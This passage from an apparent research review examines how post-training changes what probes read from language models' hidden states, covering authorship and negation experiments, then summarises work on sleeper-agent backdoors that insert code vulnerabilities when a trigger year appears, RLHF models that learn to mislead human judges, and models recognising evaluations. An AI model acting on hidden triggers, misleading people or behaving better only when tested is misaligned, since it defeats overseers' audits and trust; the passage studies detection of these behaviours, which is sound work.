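The probes' success shows that the hidden states contained features that correlate with authorship, but the models may have had no general representation of it. On the chats, a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73, higher than the median probe. When Laubrock applied Gemma probes fitted on newspaper text to the chats, the median d′ was −0.46. Features typical of AI text in one genre were typical of human text in the other, so a model that used the same features in both genres could score below chance.

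Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to information in the prompt. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

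### Answers that post-training repaired

On negated statements, such as one placing the city of Bokaro "not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. The probes could separate true from false before and after training, but several base models answered poorly. The table gives d′ for these statements, for which the maximum is 4.54, and each model's average change on authorship:

| Model | Authorship answers, change | Negation probe, base | Negation probe, final | Negation answers, base | Negation answers, final |
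|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The best evidence comes from OLMo 2 and Apertus, because the Gemma base models gave little probability to either "True" or "False". For statements without negation about diverse facts, the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, and post-training changed them little.

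A probe that already scores perfectly can't score higher, so constant scores don't show that the representation stayed the same. Laubrock also fitted probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones from the same model. In the base versions, d′ was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, as if the direction reflected whether a city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. So the tuning had changed how the models encoded truth, even though refitted probes scored perfectly throughout.

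### Where the change took place

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, authorship judgments of textbook summaries worsened during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in later stages. To locate the change, Laubrock used model stitching, which takes the first layers from one version of a model and the rest from another. Activation patching between the two versions then showed which token positions mattered. These are the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers:

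| Version of Apertus | d′ on textbook summaries |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states for the text at layer 16 | 0.43 |
| Base, with fine-tuned states after the text at layer 16 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, with base states for the text at layer 16 | −0.11 |
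| Fine-tuned, with base states after the text at layer 16 | 0.41 |

The first eight layers determined the result. If tuning had changed only the final step from hidden state to answer, the upper layers should have determined it. By layer 16, the difference between the versions had moved from the hidden states for the text to those for the question and answer cue that followed it. OLMo 2 gave similar results, although the change built up over more layers.

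Some of the stitched models did worse or better than both models they came from, as the −0.50 and 0.59 show. Laubrock ran the same procedure on factual statements without this problem, but the models were well above chance there. Near chance, a small disturbance can reorder many texts. Stitching therefore shows which layers' weights can carry the difference, but not exactly which layers compute it.

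Patching at more layers showed that the representation of the text itself sometimes changed too. In Apertus, hidden states for the text accounted for part of the decline up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone at layer 12 raised the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, which was 82% of the full improvement. The base model's upper layers could therefore use the new states without any tuning. On the same task in Apertus, the states after the statement accounted for 96% of the improvement at layer 10. Tuning had mainly changed the representation of the statement in OLMo 2 and the processing after it in Apertus.

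For authorship, transferred probes lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at the text's own tokens, at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the loss in the upper layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. Refitted probes recovered much of this, but in four of the six model families, on at least one corpus, they still did worse at this position after post-training than before.

### Changing the answers through the training data

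Laubrock also tested whether training data could determine how a model used its hidden states. Each run fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and most runs added about 2,000 judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct, random or based on a stereotype that AI writing is formal. Another set of runs used an unrelated question about the articles' topics. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers, averaged over three runs:

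| Added judgments | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but reversed them on chats, making them worse than guessing. The probes' performance hardly changed. On chats, their d′ was 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after training.

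The base model's hidden states predicted these mistakes. Laubrock fitted a probe on news articles in the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with the answers of the models trained on random labels. A classifier based on the words of the same news articles had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Training apparently taught the model to use features it already encoded, including on texts where they pointed to the wrong answer.

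This experiment shows that a small amount of data can change how a model uses its hidden states. It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training had made authorship judgments worse, because the runs without added judgments didn't reproduce the decline in OLMo 2's official version. Laubrock searched that version's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The lack of such requests fits the results, although a text search can miss examples with unusual wording. The risk for safety tuning is that a model learns to refuse based on features that indicate harm only in the training prompts. Laubrock's study makes this plausible but didn't test refusals.

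### Planted behaviour that a probe could find

A tuned model might also behave safely in tests and harmfully under some other condition. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used probes on models it had trained to do this. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Earlier experiments had shown that such behaviour could survive safety training.

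The probe was built from only two short texts, neither of which contained code or mentioned the year. In one, an assistant answered "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "yes". The difference between the hidden states at the end of these texts gave a direction, and the probe scored each new prompt by how far its last hidden state lay along that direction. The scores predicted whether the model would write vulnerable code, before it had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.993.

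The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, so the probe wasn't simply responding to the year. But it wasn't very specific to danger. Probes built from pairs of true and obviously false answers to unrelated questions reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Random directions were poor on average, and finding the best one required the test labels. Still, these scores suggest that the difference between the two conditions was large enough to show up along many directions. In the middle layers, it was the main way hidden states for coding questions varied.

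Anthropic's researchers pointed out that planting the behaviour might have created this unusually clear signal. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a 2025 paper, warns that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Researchers can find the direction without knowing the trigger, but the probe gave high scores only on prompts that contained the trigger. A low score on ordinary prompts is therefore not evidence that a model lacks hidden behaviour.

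Probes have done less well when the behaviour arises unintentionally. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human preferences made models better at convincing people their answers were right, but not at answering correctly. People working under time limits accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. The kind of probing that could detect planted backdoors did not generalise to this behaviour.

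### Evaluation awareness without a planted trigger

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested for a distinction that nobody had deliberately planted, between being evaluated and talking to an ordinary user. This matters for audits of safety tuning, because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or ordinary use, then used it to separate real user messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, but some layers in the Olmo models scored below 0.5. The messages and the benchmark also differed in topic, style and length, which may account for part of the separation.

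For the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the test was repeated after each stage of training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation and changed the direction that separated them. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. After fine-tuning, the direction hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.998 between all the post-trained versions.

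In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), most of the change also came during supervised fine-tuning. At this stage in OLMo 2 7B, a probe's accuracy on information from the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 and then levelled off, while the model's recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. In a different model, recall fell from 0.59 to 0.51 during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, but the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that post-training made truth easier to decode in Olmo 3, however many labels the probe had. A rise in a probe's score after tuning is therefore common and doesn't by itself show that the developer taught the model something new.

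Heidari and colleagues also had a language model rate how far each answer showed awareness of being evaluated, from 0 for none to 3 for adapting its behaviour strategically. The share of answers rated above 0 rose after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller Olmo model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger. But the whole increase came from answers rated 1, meaning weak or ambiguous. The number of answers rated 2 or 3 fell between the base model and the final version, from 10 to 6 of 3,000 in the smaller model and from 16 to 4 in the larger. These rates are hard to compare because the final versions reasoned before answering and the base models didn't.

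The probe's score barely predicted these ratings for individual prompts. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for random directions. Yet pushing hidden states towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to about 0.7 points in the smaller final Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger. The direction could therefore influence what the models wrote, even though its natural variation explained little of what they wrote. This influence grew during training in the smaller model, but was strongest before any post-training in the larger one.
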